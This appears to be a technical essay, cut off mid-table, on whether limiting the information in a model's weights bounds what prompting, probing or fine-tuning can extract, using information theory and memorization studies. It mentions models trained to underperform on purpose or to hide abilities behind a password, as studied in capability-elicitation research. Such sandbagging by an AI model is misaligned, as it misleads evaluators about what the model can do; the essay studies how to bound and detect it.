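# Can limiting the information in a model's weights bound what any elicitation method extracts?

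## The question and the information theory it needs

A language model consists of a fixed program and a long list of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training data well, so a trained model differs from an untrained one only in its weights. Before release, developers and outside testers try to find out what a model can do, especially whether it could help someone break into computers or make a biological weapon. They give it tasks and score the results. The score depends heavily on how they test the model, so much of their work is elicitation. An elicitation method is any procedure that gets knowledge or behaviour out of a model, such as a carefully worded prompt, a reading of the model's internal signals, or a further round of training.

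A model that does a task in such a test can do it, but when a model fails, a better method might have succeeded. The test result is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from computer security. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a type of memory error. Project Naptime later gave the same model better supporting software, and it then exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts.

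A safety claim needs an upper bound on what an attacker could extract by any method, including methods nobody has tried. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets testers a more modest target, the score that a motivated bad actor could reach with comparable effort. Even for that target, it finds "no clear boundary" for how much elicitation is enough, because some further improvement is always possible. Deliberate underperformance makes testing harder still, and Mahran's *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that no test of behaviour alone can expose a model that exactly imitates a weaker one.

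Clean test results still provide some evidence about how often a model produces harmful output. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a model did so on 1% of prompts, a run of 299 prompts without any harmful output would occur less than 5% of the time, so such a run is decent evidence against a 1% rate. But that rate applies only to one way of prompting the model. Kaur finds that a null result, however many prompts it includes, leaves the odds that some elicitation procedure could produce a rare output roughly unchanged.

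An alternative to considering elicitation methods one by one is to examine their common input, the weights. Processing cannot create information about a secret that its inputs do not carry, so if the weights hold little information about the secret, every method should extract little, including methods no one has tried. Privacy researchers already reason this way. In *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*, Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025) want an audit of training data leakage that does not depend on the attack, because "failure of one attack does not imply safety against others". Turning the argument about weights into a theorem requires specifying what is random, what counts as information, and what counts as processing.

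### Training as a random map

Information theory relates random quantities to one another, and a finished model is a single fixed list of numbers. The randomness has to come from the process that produced it. Training starts from random initial weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs on the same dataset end in different places. Write D for the dataset, S for these random choices and W for the resulting weights:

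W = Train(D, S)

A dataset therefore determines a distribution of possible weights, P(W | D). *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) uses this setup to study how to make a network forget part of its training data. If training is deterministic, the distribution is a single point, and the framework still applies.

Measuring what the weights reveal about the data requires treating the data as random too. Abdelghafar and colleagues start with N possible data points and include each in the training set by an independent random draw. The final weights are then random because of both the choice of data and the order of training, and we can ask how many bits they carry about whether a particular point was included. More generally, let the secret Y be a random quantity that affects the weights W only through the training data D. It might be a password somewhere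 in the dataset, or whether a certain document was there. These variables form a chain, Y → D → W, in which each depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor.

### Elicitation as a function of the weights

Prompting leaves the weights alone. The attacker supplies a text a, the model draws random numbers r to choose its words, and the output is

O = f(W, a, r)

In Mahran's terms, a prompt is a further input to the same agent, whereas fine-tuning produces a different agent. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), a study of models that underperform on purpose, makes the same distinction between methods. Few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples before the question, and writing the opening words of the model's reply for it both change only the input. An attacker can also adapt, choosing the second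 prompt after reading the first answer. Each new prompt is still a function of the weights, the attacker's materials and some random draws, so the whole transcript is too, however many prompts it contains.

Probing skips the reply and reads the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes while it processes an input x. Calling these h(W, x), and calling the attacker's decoding rule c,

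O = c(h(W, x), a, r)

where a now includes any labelled examples the attacker used to build the rule. The experiments in *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) include a clean case. Researchers had fine-tuned models to give hints about one secret English word without ever stating it. The probing methods had to recover the word from activations on a generic prompt, with no access to the model's response.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset of the attacker's choosing, takes two steps. It first makes new weights, and then someone prompts or probes the new model:

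W′ = Tune(W, a, r), then O = f(W′, a, r)

The random part can be large. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), each run trains for 100 steps and updates only a randomly chosen fraction of the weights. Fine-tuning is also the method that most often reveals abilities a prompt-based test missed. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) trained models to hide some abilities unless the prompt contained a password. They found that fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often restored those abilities in full without the password, but warn that the method may fail where good demonstrations are unavailable. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half the performance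 gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. These results suggest that much of what fine-tuning brings out was already in the original weights.

All of these methods, alone or in combination, have the form

O = e(W, A, R)

where A is everything the attacker brings and R is all the chance involved. The letter A stands for the side information, and for the moment assume that neither it nor R adds anything about Y to what the weights hold. The choice of e falls under the same condition, since selecting a processing function can itself bring in outside information, as the blogger lydianottingham points out.

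### Measuring information

Entropy measures uncertainty about a random quantity before anyone observes it:

H(Y) = Σ P(y) log₂ (1 / P(y))

The sum runs over the possible values y, and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The textbook *Information Theory* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2023) illustrates the formula with a guessing game in which four answers have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A player who asks about the most likely answer first needs an average of 1.75 yes-or-no questions, which equals the entropy in bits.

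Conditional entropy, H(Y | W), is the uncertainty about Y that remains on average after someone has seen W. The difference is the mutual information:

I(Y; W) = H(Y) − H(Y | W)

The mutual information between W and Y is the average number of bits by which seeing W reduces uncertainty about Y, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. Because it is an average, a particular set of weights can reveal more about Y than the mutual information indicates. A particular observation can also increase uncertainty, as Polyanskiy and Wu show with an example, even though observing reduces uncertainty on average.

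The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

It is zero only when P and Q are equal and grows as they come apart. It is not symmetric, and it is infinite if P allows an outcome that Q rules out. Mutual information is a special case:

I(Y; W) = average over y of KL(P(W | y) ‖ P(W))

So the weights carry information about the secret to the extent that changing the secret would have changed the distribution the weights were drawn from.

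### The data processing inequality

Suppose Y → W → O is a chain, meaning that once W is fixed, the output O has no further connection with Y. The data processing inequality then states that

I(Y; O) ≤ I(Y; W)

The proof uses one tool, the chain rule, which splits the information that a pair of quantities carries into the information from one of them plus whatever the other adds. Polyanskiy and Wu prove the inequality this way, as do the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*. Apply the rule to the pair (W, O) in both orders:

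I(Y; W, O) = I(Y; W) + I(Y; O | W)

I(Y; W, O) = I(Y; O) + I(Y; W | O)

The last term in the upper line is zero because O adds no information about Y once W is known. Setting the right-hand sides equal therefore gives I(Y; W) = I(Y; O) + I(Y; W | O). Mutual information is never negative, so I(Y; W) is at least I(Y; O). The term I(Y; W | O) is the information about Y that the elicitation method failed to extract.

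The proof does not depend on the attacker's skill, computing power or number of attempts, so the result also covers methods nobody has invented yet. It applies to testers too, and Kaur uses the same theorem to show that rescoring or reformatting a benchmark's results cannot increase the evidence they contain.

The KL form compares two possible origins of a model. Let P and Q be two distributions of weights, and apply the same elicitation method to a draw from each. The outputs are at most as far apart as the weights were:

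KL(P_O ‖ Q_O) ≤ KL(P_W ‖ Q_W)

Golatkar and colleagues use this form. Their P is the distribution of weights after a network is trained on all the data and then "scrubbed" to remove some of it. Their Q, the reference distribution, is the distribution of weights in networks that never saw the removed data. If the divergence between P and Q is zero, no readout of the weights can distinguish a scrubbed network from one that never saw those data. The comparison also excludes what an attacker could have guessed anyway. For example, anyone can guess that a deleted set of face photographs mostly showed people with two eyes, so a correct guess about this doesn't mean the network failed to forget the photographs.

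A short calculation connects the two forms. For any reference distribution Q that does not depend on the secret,

average over y of KL(P(W | y) ‖ Q) = I(Y; W) + KL(P(W) ‖ Q)

The last term is never negative, so the left-hand side is an upper bound on the mutual information. If a developer keeps the weights close to a suitable reference whatever the secret is, this therefore limits what any readout can reveal about the secret.

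### One noisy bit

Let Y be a fair coin flip, and suppose that training copies it into the weights with an 11% chance of flipping it on the way. Before seeing the weights, an attacker faces 1 bit of uncertainty. Afterwards the uncertainty is

0.11 log₂ (1/0.11) + 0.89 log₂ (1/0.89) ≈ 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50 bit

so the weights carry 0.50 bit about the coin. The obvious strategy is to take the stored value at face value, which gives the right answer 89% of the time.

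No strategy does better, and the half bit alone is enough to prove it. For any method that ends in a guess, let q be the probability that the guess is wrong. Someone who knows the guess needs only to learn whether it was wrong to know Y, so the remaining uncertainty about Y is at most the entropy of an event with probability q. By the data processing inequality, that uncertainty is at least 0.50 bit. An event with probability below 0.11 has less entropy than that, so q must be at least 0.11.

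The answer might pass through the same noise again on its way out, for example if the model's replies were unreliable. The reply is then correct when neither pass flips the answer or both do, which has probability 0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80, and about 0.29 bit survives. Polyanskiy and Wu give a general rule that each pass through this kind of noise multiplies the information by at most (1 − 2 × 0.11)², or about 0.61. Here the rule allows 0.30 bit, slightly more than the actual 0.29.

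A tester who asks once sees 80% accuracy. If the noise in the replies is fresh each time, taking the majority of three replies raises accuracy to about 86%, and further repetition brings it closer to a limit of 89%. Test scores rise with effort in the same way, but the scores alone don't show where the rise must stop. The inequality provides that ceiling, which depends on all the weights. If training had stored three copies of the coin flip with independent errors, a majority vote among them would be right almost 97% of the time. Bounding the information in only one copy would therefore do little to limit what a tester could extract from all three.

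### The guarantee and two threats to it

The proposed guarantee is that if the weights carry at most ε bits of mutual information about a stated secret, no elicitation method can extract more than ε bits about it. This assumes that the attacker's other inputs add no information about the secret beyond what the weights hold. Differential privacy gives a closely related guarantee by limiting how much any single record can affect the outcome of training.

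The theorem holds, but its condition is hard to establish, partly because of how neural networks learn. Golatkar and colleagues can remove all information about the chosen data exactly when the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is quadratic. A quadratic loss is shaped like a smooth bowl with a single lowest point, so one can calculate how the weights would have moved without those data. Real networks have non-convex losses, with many valleys, and a small change in the data can send training into a different one. Adding enough random noise to the weights would still drive the divergence towards zero, but, as Golatkar and colleagues note, it would also make the model useless.

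The other obstacle is that the guarantee may not be well defined. For a single photograph or medical record, the reference distribution is clear enough. It is the distribution of models that training would have produced without that item. An ability such as writing malware draws on countless documents that also teach ordinary programming, so it is unclear which data to leave out or what random quantity Y should represent. Golatkar and colleagues acknowledge a version of this difficulty, noting that they refer to the "information" in one set of weights although the usual definition applies only to random variables.

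## What the bound guarantees, premise by premise

The guarantee of ε bits assumed that attackers bring nothing of their own that bears on the secret. Real attackers have documents, fine-tuning data and background knowledge. Let Z combine this side information A with the random draws R, so that every output has the form O = e(W, Z). The argument from the weights to the attacker's success then runs as follows:

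1. The secret Y is random, with a stated prior (the probabilities of its possible values before anyone sees the model).
2. The attacker's output depends on Y only through the weights W and the side information Z.
3. The weights carry little information about Y.
4. So the attacker has little chance of finding out Y.

As it stands this argument is invalid, and each repair changes what a developer would have to prove.

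### The prior

Mutual information measures a fall in uncertainty, so it requires an initial level of uncertainty. As Cuff and Yu (2016) point out in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, the quantity has no meaning until someone assigns probabilities to the possible datasets.

Suppose a model's training data include a customer's four-digit PIN. If all 10,000 PINs are equally likely, the PIN has an entropy of 13.3 bits and a blind guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. If a tenth of customers choose 1234, a blind guess of 1234 is right a tenth of the time, and no limit on the weights can lower that rate. Limiting the information in the weights can therefore bound only how far they raise the attacker's chances above this baseline.

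The prior also affects how much information the weights carry. Suppose they reveal only whether the PIN is 1234. Under the uniform prior, they carry about 0.0015 bits on average, because the answer is almost always no. If half of all customers chose 1234, the same weights would carry a full bit, and a developer who had assumed the uniform prior would have underestimated the leak by a factor of nearly 700. To avoid this, Cuff and Yu take the largest value over all possible priors, so the limit depends only on the training procedure. This works for a PIN or a password, but a settled fact of chemistry is the same in every training run, so it is unclear what prior it could have.

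### What the attacker brings

The premise that outputs depend on Y only through W and Z holds almost by definition, provided Z is complete. A model with a web search tool, for instance, reads outside documents while it answers, and those documents belong in Z. The data processing inequality then applies to the pair (W, Z), a form that Scarlett and Cevher (2019) give in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*. The chain rule splits the result in two:

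I(Y; O) ≤ I(Y; W, Z) = I(Y; W) + I(Y; Z | W)

The first term on the right is the information in the weights, and the second is what the side information adds for someone who already has the weights. A developer may want to limit only the first term and disclaim responsibility for the second as the attacker's own contribution.

A one-time pad, an unbreakable cipher, shows why this fails. Let the secret Y be four random bits, say 1011, and let K be a random key of the same length, say 0110. Flipping each bit of Y where the key has a 1 gives 1101, and the weights store only that. Someone who finds 1101 learns nothing about Y, because each of the 16 possible secrets would produce 1101 under exactly one key, and all keys are equally likely. The key alone also reveals nothing about Y, but anyone who has both can undo the flips and recover it. In the identity above, the first term is zero and the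 second is 4 bits.

Applying the chain rule in the other order gives

I(Y; W, Z) = I(Y; Z) + I(Y; W | Z)

Now the key contributes zero and the weights contribute all 4 bits. This version is more useful, because I(Y; Z) is what the attacker could find out without the model. The third premise should therefore limit I(Y; W | Z), the information that the weights add to what the attacker already holds. The data processing inequality has a matching form:

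I(Y; O | Z) ≤ I(Y; W | Z)

Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, prove that under fairly mild conditions, any useful release of data can be combined with some piece of outside information to reveal a secret that neither reveals alone. The problem is therefore not limited to the unrealistic case where a developer encrypts a secret into a model and publishes the key. Their example is a database that reveals the average height of women of different nationalities. An attacker who has read that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can use the database to work out her exact height.

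The proof generalises the example. Dwork and Naor write that "the obstacle is usefulness itself", because a useful release lets people learn some answers they could not have predicted. They distil a nearly random string from those answers and use it as a key to encrypt the secret. The encrypted secret is the side information, which is useless alone but lets anyone who has the release recover the secret.

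So a developer cannot hope to keep I(Y; W | Z) small for every conceivable Z. Dwork and Naor concede that their attacker is "arguably contrived", since someone with access to the database has to prepare the side information. A guarantee can still hold if it specifies which side information it allows, and in two cases the weights give away no more than they would to an attacker with nothing:

- **Z is independent of Y and W taken together.** Conditioning on it then changes nothing, and I(Y; W | Z) equals I(Y; W). The key of the one-time pad fails this test, because it is independent of the secret and of the weights separately but not of the pair.
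- **Z carries information about Y but has no other connection with W.** An example is a colleague's vague memory of a password that is also in the training data. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, note that I(Y; W | Z) cannot exceed I(Y; W) in this case. The attacker ends up with at most the sum of what the two sources hold.

Side information is dangerous when it has something else in common with the weights, as the key and the remark about Lithuanian women do. Much of the side information an attacker could use comes from the same web pages as the training data, so a developer cannot assume that either safe case applies.

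Conditioning on too much is also a mistake. Suppose a password appears in two training records and Z is one of them. An attacker who holds that record already knows the password, so I(Y; W | Z) is zero even if the weights contain the password in full. An attacker without the record could still read the password from the weights. Cuff and Yu raise this problem for differential privacy, which in effect assumes an attacker who knows every record but one. The limit on I(Y; W | Z) has to hold for each Z that an attacker might plausibly have, and also for an attacker with no side information.

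### From bits to success rates

Fano's inequality converts information into error rates. It extends the argument about the noisy coin to a secret with M possible values. If the attacker's guess is wrong, which happens with probability q, there is now a further question of which of the other M − 1 values is right. Writing h(q) for the entropy of an event with probability q, this gives

H(Y | O) ≤ h(q) + q log₂(M − 1)

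If all M values are equally likely, a slightly looser version is easier to use:

q ≥ 1 − (I(Y; O) + 1) / log₂ M

Take a random 20-bit password, which has about a million possible values, and weights that carry 4 bits about it. By the formula, an attacker with no side information must fail at least 75% of the time. The bound can't rule out a fairly high success rate because the 4 bits are an average. If a fifth of training runs stored the whole password and the others stored nothing, the weights would carry 4 bits and the attacker would succeed 20% of the time. If every run instead stored exactly 4 of the 20 bits, the attacker would have only a 1 in 65,536 chance of guessing the rest.

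As Scarlett and Cevher warn, the looser version is useless for a yes-or-no secret because its right-hand side is never positive. For a fair coin flip, the exact version gives h(q) ≥ 1 − I(Y; O). When I(Y; O) is small, the largest possible advantage over chance is proportional to its square root. Weights that carry 0.01 bit about the flip allow up to 56% accuracy, and reducing that a hundredfold, to 0.0001 bit, still allows up to 50.6%.

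A limit above 1 bit does not protect a single yes-or-no answer. Golatkar and colleagues illustrate their scrubbing method with a case in which less than 1 nat (about 1.44 bits) of information about the forgotten data remains accessible. A bound at that level would still allow someone to learn any one yes-or-no property of that data with certainty.

The bound is more useful for longer lists of secrets. Let Y be 1,000 independent facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and let the weights carry at most 100 bits about the whole list. Whatever the elicitation method, an attacker without side information still has at least 900 of the original 1,000 bits of uncertainty. Uncertainty about the list cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties about each fact, so the average fact keeps at least 0.9 bit. An error rate of 31.6% has an entropy of 0.9 bit, and because the graph of h bends downwards,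 making some answers more reliable than others cannot reduce the average error below that rate. Average accuracy is therefore at most about 68%.

*Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata* (Ambainis, Nayak and colleagues) proves the same result as a statement about storage. Storing m random bits so that a reader can recover any chosen bit with probability p takes at least (1 − h(p))m bits.

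Ambainis and colleagues show how an attacker could get close to the 68% ceiling by spreading the 100 bits of information over the whole list. Knowing 100 of the facts and guessing the other 900 would average only 55%. There is a collection of roughly 2¹⁰⁰ strings, each 1,000 bits long, such that every possible list of answers differs from at least one of them in at most about 316 places. Naming the closest string takes about 100 bits, and reading the answers from it gives 68% accuracy. The full construction needs some extra bits, but their number grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so for long lists the ceiling is close to what an attacker could achieve.

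The bound applies only to average accuracy. The same 100 bits could reveal 100 particular facts with certainty, so a developer can't rely on the bound to protect the ten most dangerous facts. That requires a separate, much smaller limit on the information about those ten.

### Average and worst-case leakage

Mutual information also averages over training runs, but a developer usually releases only one model. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a certificate based on mutual information must therefore specify whether it holds for every release, on average, or with a stated probability.

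Consider a random secret of one million bits and two training procedures. One always stores the first 1,000 bits of the secret. The other stores the entire secret in one run out of every thousand, chosen at random, and otherwise stores nothing. Both carry 1,000 bits of mutual information, yet the risks are very different:

| | Always stores 1,000 bits | Stores everything once in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
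| Mutual information | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Chance of guessing the whole secret | 1 in 2⁹⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Maximal leakage (defined below) | 1,000 bits | about 999,990 bits |

Ben-Aroya, Regev and de Wolf (2007), in *A Hypercontractive Inequality for Matrix-Valued Functions*, use a similar example to explain why arguments from average information cannot limit the chance of recovering many bits at once. Their example stores all n bits of a string a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, so it carries n/4 bits on average. But they prove that if the storage has a fixed size below about 0.7n bits, the chance of recovering k chosen bits falls exponentially as k grows.

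Mutual information can even rank two releases in the wrong order by how easily an attacker can guess the secret. Issa and colleagues repeat an example by Smith, shown here for an 80-bit secret. The first release reveals the whole secret if it is a multiple of 8 and otherwise reveals only that it is not. The second always reveals the first 11 bits. The first has lower mutual information, at 10.2 bits against 11, but it lets an attacker guess the secret correctly at least one time in eight, compared with 1 in 2⁶⁹ for the second.

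Issa and colleagues propose maximal leakage as a better measure. They define it by what an attacker can do. Let U be anything that depends on the secret, such as the password itself, its first letter or the name of its owner. Compare the chance of guessing U correctly from the weights with the chance of guessing it blindly, and take the largest such ratio over all possible choices of U. The logarithm of that ratio is the maximal leakage. The definition involves infinitely many possible U, but Issa and colleagues prove that when Y and W each have finitely many possible values it reduces to a short formula:

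L(Y → W) = log₂ Σ max P(w | y)

The sum runs over all possible weights w, and for each w the maximum is over the secrets y that have non-zero prior probability. If the secret has no effect on training, each term is simply the probability of w. The terms then add up to 1 and the leakage is zero. For every U, the formula guarantees that

P(correct guess of U from W) ≤ 2^L × P(best blind guess of U)

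If training copies a coin flip with an 11% error rate, the sum is 0.89 + 0.89 = 1.78. The maximal leakage is therefore 0.83 bit, compared with 0.50 bit of mutual information. The guarantee caps an attacker's accuracy at 1.78 × 0.5 = 0.89, which is exactly the accuracy an attacker can reach.

Maximal leakage satisfies a data processing inequality, so a limit on it also covers every elicitation method. The guarantee does not weaken if the attacker chooses what to guess after seeing the weights, or makes several guesses, provided the comparison allows as many blind guesses. It also requires much weaker assumptions about the prior, because the leakage depends only on which secrets are possible, not on how likely each one is. Weights that reveal whether a PIN is 1234 leak 1 bit under any prior that allows all PINs. For an attacker with side information, Issa and colleagues calculate the leakage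 for each possible value of Z and take the largest, which is 4 bits for the one-time pad above. Maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information, so the 68% ceiling applies to it as well.

A limit on maximal leakage helps most when the secret is hard to guess. If the leakage about the 1,000 facts is at most 100 bits, it multiplies an attacker's chance of guessing correctly by at most 2¹⁰⁰. The chance of getting the whole list right is then at most 1 in 2⁹⁰⁰. For a single fact, a blind guess is right half the time, so the bound is far above 1 and guarantees nothing.

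Limits on maximal leakage can also be much harder to achieve than limits on mutual information. Suppose a secret number is drawn from a bell curve and hidden by adding independent bell-curve noise. As the noise grows, mutual information falls towards zero, but maximal leakage remains infinite because its formula gives full weight to extreme values of the secret that almost never occur. Issa and colleagues show that estimating maximal leakage from samples requires a number of samples almost proportional to the number of possible outputs, which is astronomical for neural network weights. In practice, a developer would have to derive the limit from the design of the training procedure.

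Even maximal leakage tolerates a disastrous release if it is rare enough, because the success rate in its guarantee is an average over possible releases. Saeidian and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, remove this average by assigning a leakage to each individual outcome:

ℓ(w) = log₂ max P(w | y) / P(w)

Here the maximum is again over possible secrets y. In the million-bit example, leakage is zero bits for a run that stores nothing and a million bits for one that stores everything. *Extremal Mechanisms for Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) requires ℓ(w) to stay below a fixed limit with probability 1, which rules out the procedure with the rare disaster. This guarantee comes closest to what someone releasing a single set of weights would want, but unlike maximal leakage, it depends on the prior's probabilities, because P(w) does.

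### Outputs and relearning

With these repairs, a limit on I(Y; W | Z) or on the corresponding maximal leakage restricts what anyone can learn about Y from the model as released. The limit covers prompting, probing, and fine-tuning on independent data. If the attacker's dataset is jointly independent of Y and W, the fine-tuned weights W′ carry no more information about Y than W did. The same holds if the attacker inspects the weights first and uses what they find to select or generate data, because the resulting dataset depends only on W and independent material.

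This helps distinguish what fine-tuning brings out from what it teaches. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on 500 of the 1,000 random facts and then asks about the other 500. The facts are independent, so the first half contains no information about the second. If the model's answers on the second half are reliably better than chance, the original weights must have contributed the information. The weights might have held it only in encrypted form, as with a one-time pad whose key is the first 500 facts, but I(Y; W | Z) would still include it.

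If the attacker's dataset contains the secret, or teaches the skill that the developer wanted to keep out, then I(Y; Z) is already large, and the fine-tuned model can answer correctly even if the original weights contributed nothing. The attacker may still care how many examples or training steps this takes, but the inequality has no term for time or effort. Rosati and colleagues prove that a model can contain zero information at release and still relearn in a single training step, though they note that their results "leave inference-time information bounds intact".

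## How many bits weights hold, and whether a cap on the total helps

A developer who wants to limit I(Y; W | Z) needs a way to establish the limit, and the simplest is the size of the file. If a model has n weights and each takes b bits to store, at most 2^(nb) different models are possible. So for any secret, any training procedure and any side information,

I(Y; W | Z) ≤ H(W) ≤ nb

The same ceiling applies to maximal leakage, because its formula sums at most 2^(nb) probabilities, none larger than 1. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each therefore holds at most 112 billion bits (14 gigabytes) of information about anything.

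### Measured capacity

Trained models appear to store much less than this. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style models on sequences of 64 random tokens (the units of text a model reads) from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. They measured memorization as the number of bits saved by using the model's predictions to compress its training data. As the datasets grew, that amount levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

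Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) made an earlier estimate in *Physics of Language Models* by training models on short biographies of invented people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, worth about 48 bits in all. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. Models reached 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Mixing in seven parts of junk text for each part of biography cut the capacity for facts seen 100 times by a further factor of 20.

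The measured number of bits per parameter depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats the random-data experiment with another family of small transformers and reports about 0.78 bits per parameter. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, searched for the smallest model that could learn every fact in a random list. They argue that earlier studies trained and tuned their models too little, and they find that the number of facts a model can learn grows exponentially with its width. Their largest list held about 700,000 bits, yet the model needed only 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table, which stores a row of numbers for each vocabulary item. Those parameters would have needed to carry about 150 bits each to hold the list, so the table, with 99% of all parameters, must have held most of it. Counting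 every parameter, Basareh and colleagues get 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for their larger lists.

Of these figures, only the file size is a guaranteed upper bound on the information in the weights. Morris and colleagues point out that training may miss the best solution, so they measure only a lower bound on capacity. They also measure what the weights hold through the model's own predictions, so their method is itself an elicitation method, and another might recover more from the same weights.

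### Room for a ten-page document

Even if 3.6 bits per parameter were a firm limit, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 25 billion bits. A ten-page document has around 30,000 characters, and a good language model can compress English to roughly one bit per character, so the document needs about 30,000 bits. The model could therefore hold about 840,000 documents of that length. The cap alone would prevent a model from storing even one complete document only if the model had fewer than about 8,300 parameters.

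Even that would not be enough if the attacker needed only part of the document, or if side information supplied the rest. As with the list of 1,000 facts, a cap on the total information does not protect specific pieces of it.

If the training records are independent, the cap does limit how much information the weights carry about the average record, because the amounts for all the records add up to no more than the total. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it has about 0.002 bits of capacity per token, or 0.12 bits for a 64-token passage. This is only a rough guide because real passages overlap in content, but experiments are consistent with it. Morris and colleagues tried to tell from a model's loss whether a passage had been in its training data. By the rule they fitted to the results, this test does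 no better than chance on the average passage once a model has seen 100 or more tokens per parameter.

A low average amount of memorization per record does little to protect the records that are exceptions. Nasr and colleagues attacked a 2023 version of ChatGPT and estimated that at least 0.852% of its training data could be extracted, as cited in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025). The extracted text included personal addresses. A dangerous document copied across many websites would also be an exception, because the model would have more chances to learn it.

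### Quantization, pruning and noise

A developer can lower the ceiling by processing the finished weights. Three common operations reduce the total in different ways.

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 lowers the maximum that a 7-billion-parameter model's weights can hold from 112 billion bits to 28 billion. Allen-Zhu and Li found that 8-bit storage did not reduce their models' capacity, while 4-bit storage cut it from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. At 0.7 bits per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter model would still have room for about 160,000 ten-page documents. Weights limited to three values can carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits each, which lowers the model's maximum to about 11 billion bits.

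What quantization removes depends on how the model stored it. In *Bits and Memories* (2026), a 410-million-parameter model reduced to 4 bits per weight lost nearly three-quarters of the passages it could recite, but a little under half of its general ability to predict text. This may help privacy, though a passage the model had learned more robustly could be among those it can still recite. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that heavily quantized small models still write rare words they can no longer define, and suggests that models store rarely seen knowledge with less redundancy.

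Training with low-precision weights from the start can produce stranger losses. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, trained models with three-valued weights on synthetic biographies. The larger models first learned many facts and then lost most of that capacity. The damage fell mainly on birth dates, which nobody had chosen for removal, while birth cities, universities and majors stayed steady. Changing the schedule for shrinking the training steps, with the same weight precision, raised the final capacity by a factor of 2.7 in one model size and 4.3 in another.

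Pruning sets many weights to zero. If a fraction p of the weights survives, the ceiling becomes

n × h(p) + p × n × b

where the first term counts the information in which weights survived. Keeping a tenth of 7 billion 16-bit weights leaves a ceiling of 3.3 + 11.2 = 14.5 billion bits. Developers usually try to prune weights that matter little to average performance, and one document barely affects that average. Forgetting all 30,000 bits of it would raise the average loss over 15 trillion training tokens by two billionths of a bit per token. A pruning method that watches only this average has almost no reason either to keep the document or to remove it.

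Noise gives a ceiling even for weights of unlimited precision. If the weights have an average square of v and the developer adds independent bell-curve noise of variance s², the noisy weights carry at most

(n / 2) × log₂(1 + v / s²)

bits about anything in the training data. Noise as large as the weights themselves leaves half a bit per weight, or 3.5 billion bits in total. To get below 30,000 bits, the noise would have to be about 400 times as large as a typical weight, and the model would be useless long before that. Noise can achieve more when it has a narrower target, such as the influence of one record in differential privacy or of a forget set in some unlearning methods.

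### Counting only the bits that matter

The file-size ceiling counts every stored digit, including digits that don't affect what the model does. A finer measure counts only the precision the weights need for the model to work. In 1993 Hinton and van Camp framed this as a message. A sender knows the correct labels for some training data, and a receiver has only the unlabelled inputs. The sender transmits a network and then corrections for its mistakes. Sending the weights less precisely saves bits but leaves more mistakes to correct. The best compromise gives the shortest total message, and the length of the part that encodes the weights is their description length.

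Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, turn this into a general definition. Choose a reference distribution Q before seeing the data. After training, blur the weights with noise, and call the resulting distribution P_noisy. Then choose the noise to minimize

average loss of the noisy weights + β × KL(P_noisy ‖ Q)

The KL divergence at the minimum is the information in the weights. β sets how heavily each bit counts in the quantity being minimized, and when β = 1 that quantity is the length of Hinton and van Camp's message. A weight contributes few bits if adding a lot of noise to it doesn't harm the model.

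The answer depends heavily on the noise and the reference. Take a single weight with a trained value of 1, bell-curve noise around it, and a bell-curve reference centred on zero. The KL divergence in bits is then:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Reference with standard deviation 1 | Reference with standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 9.3 |

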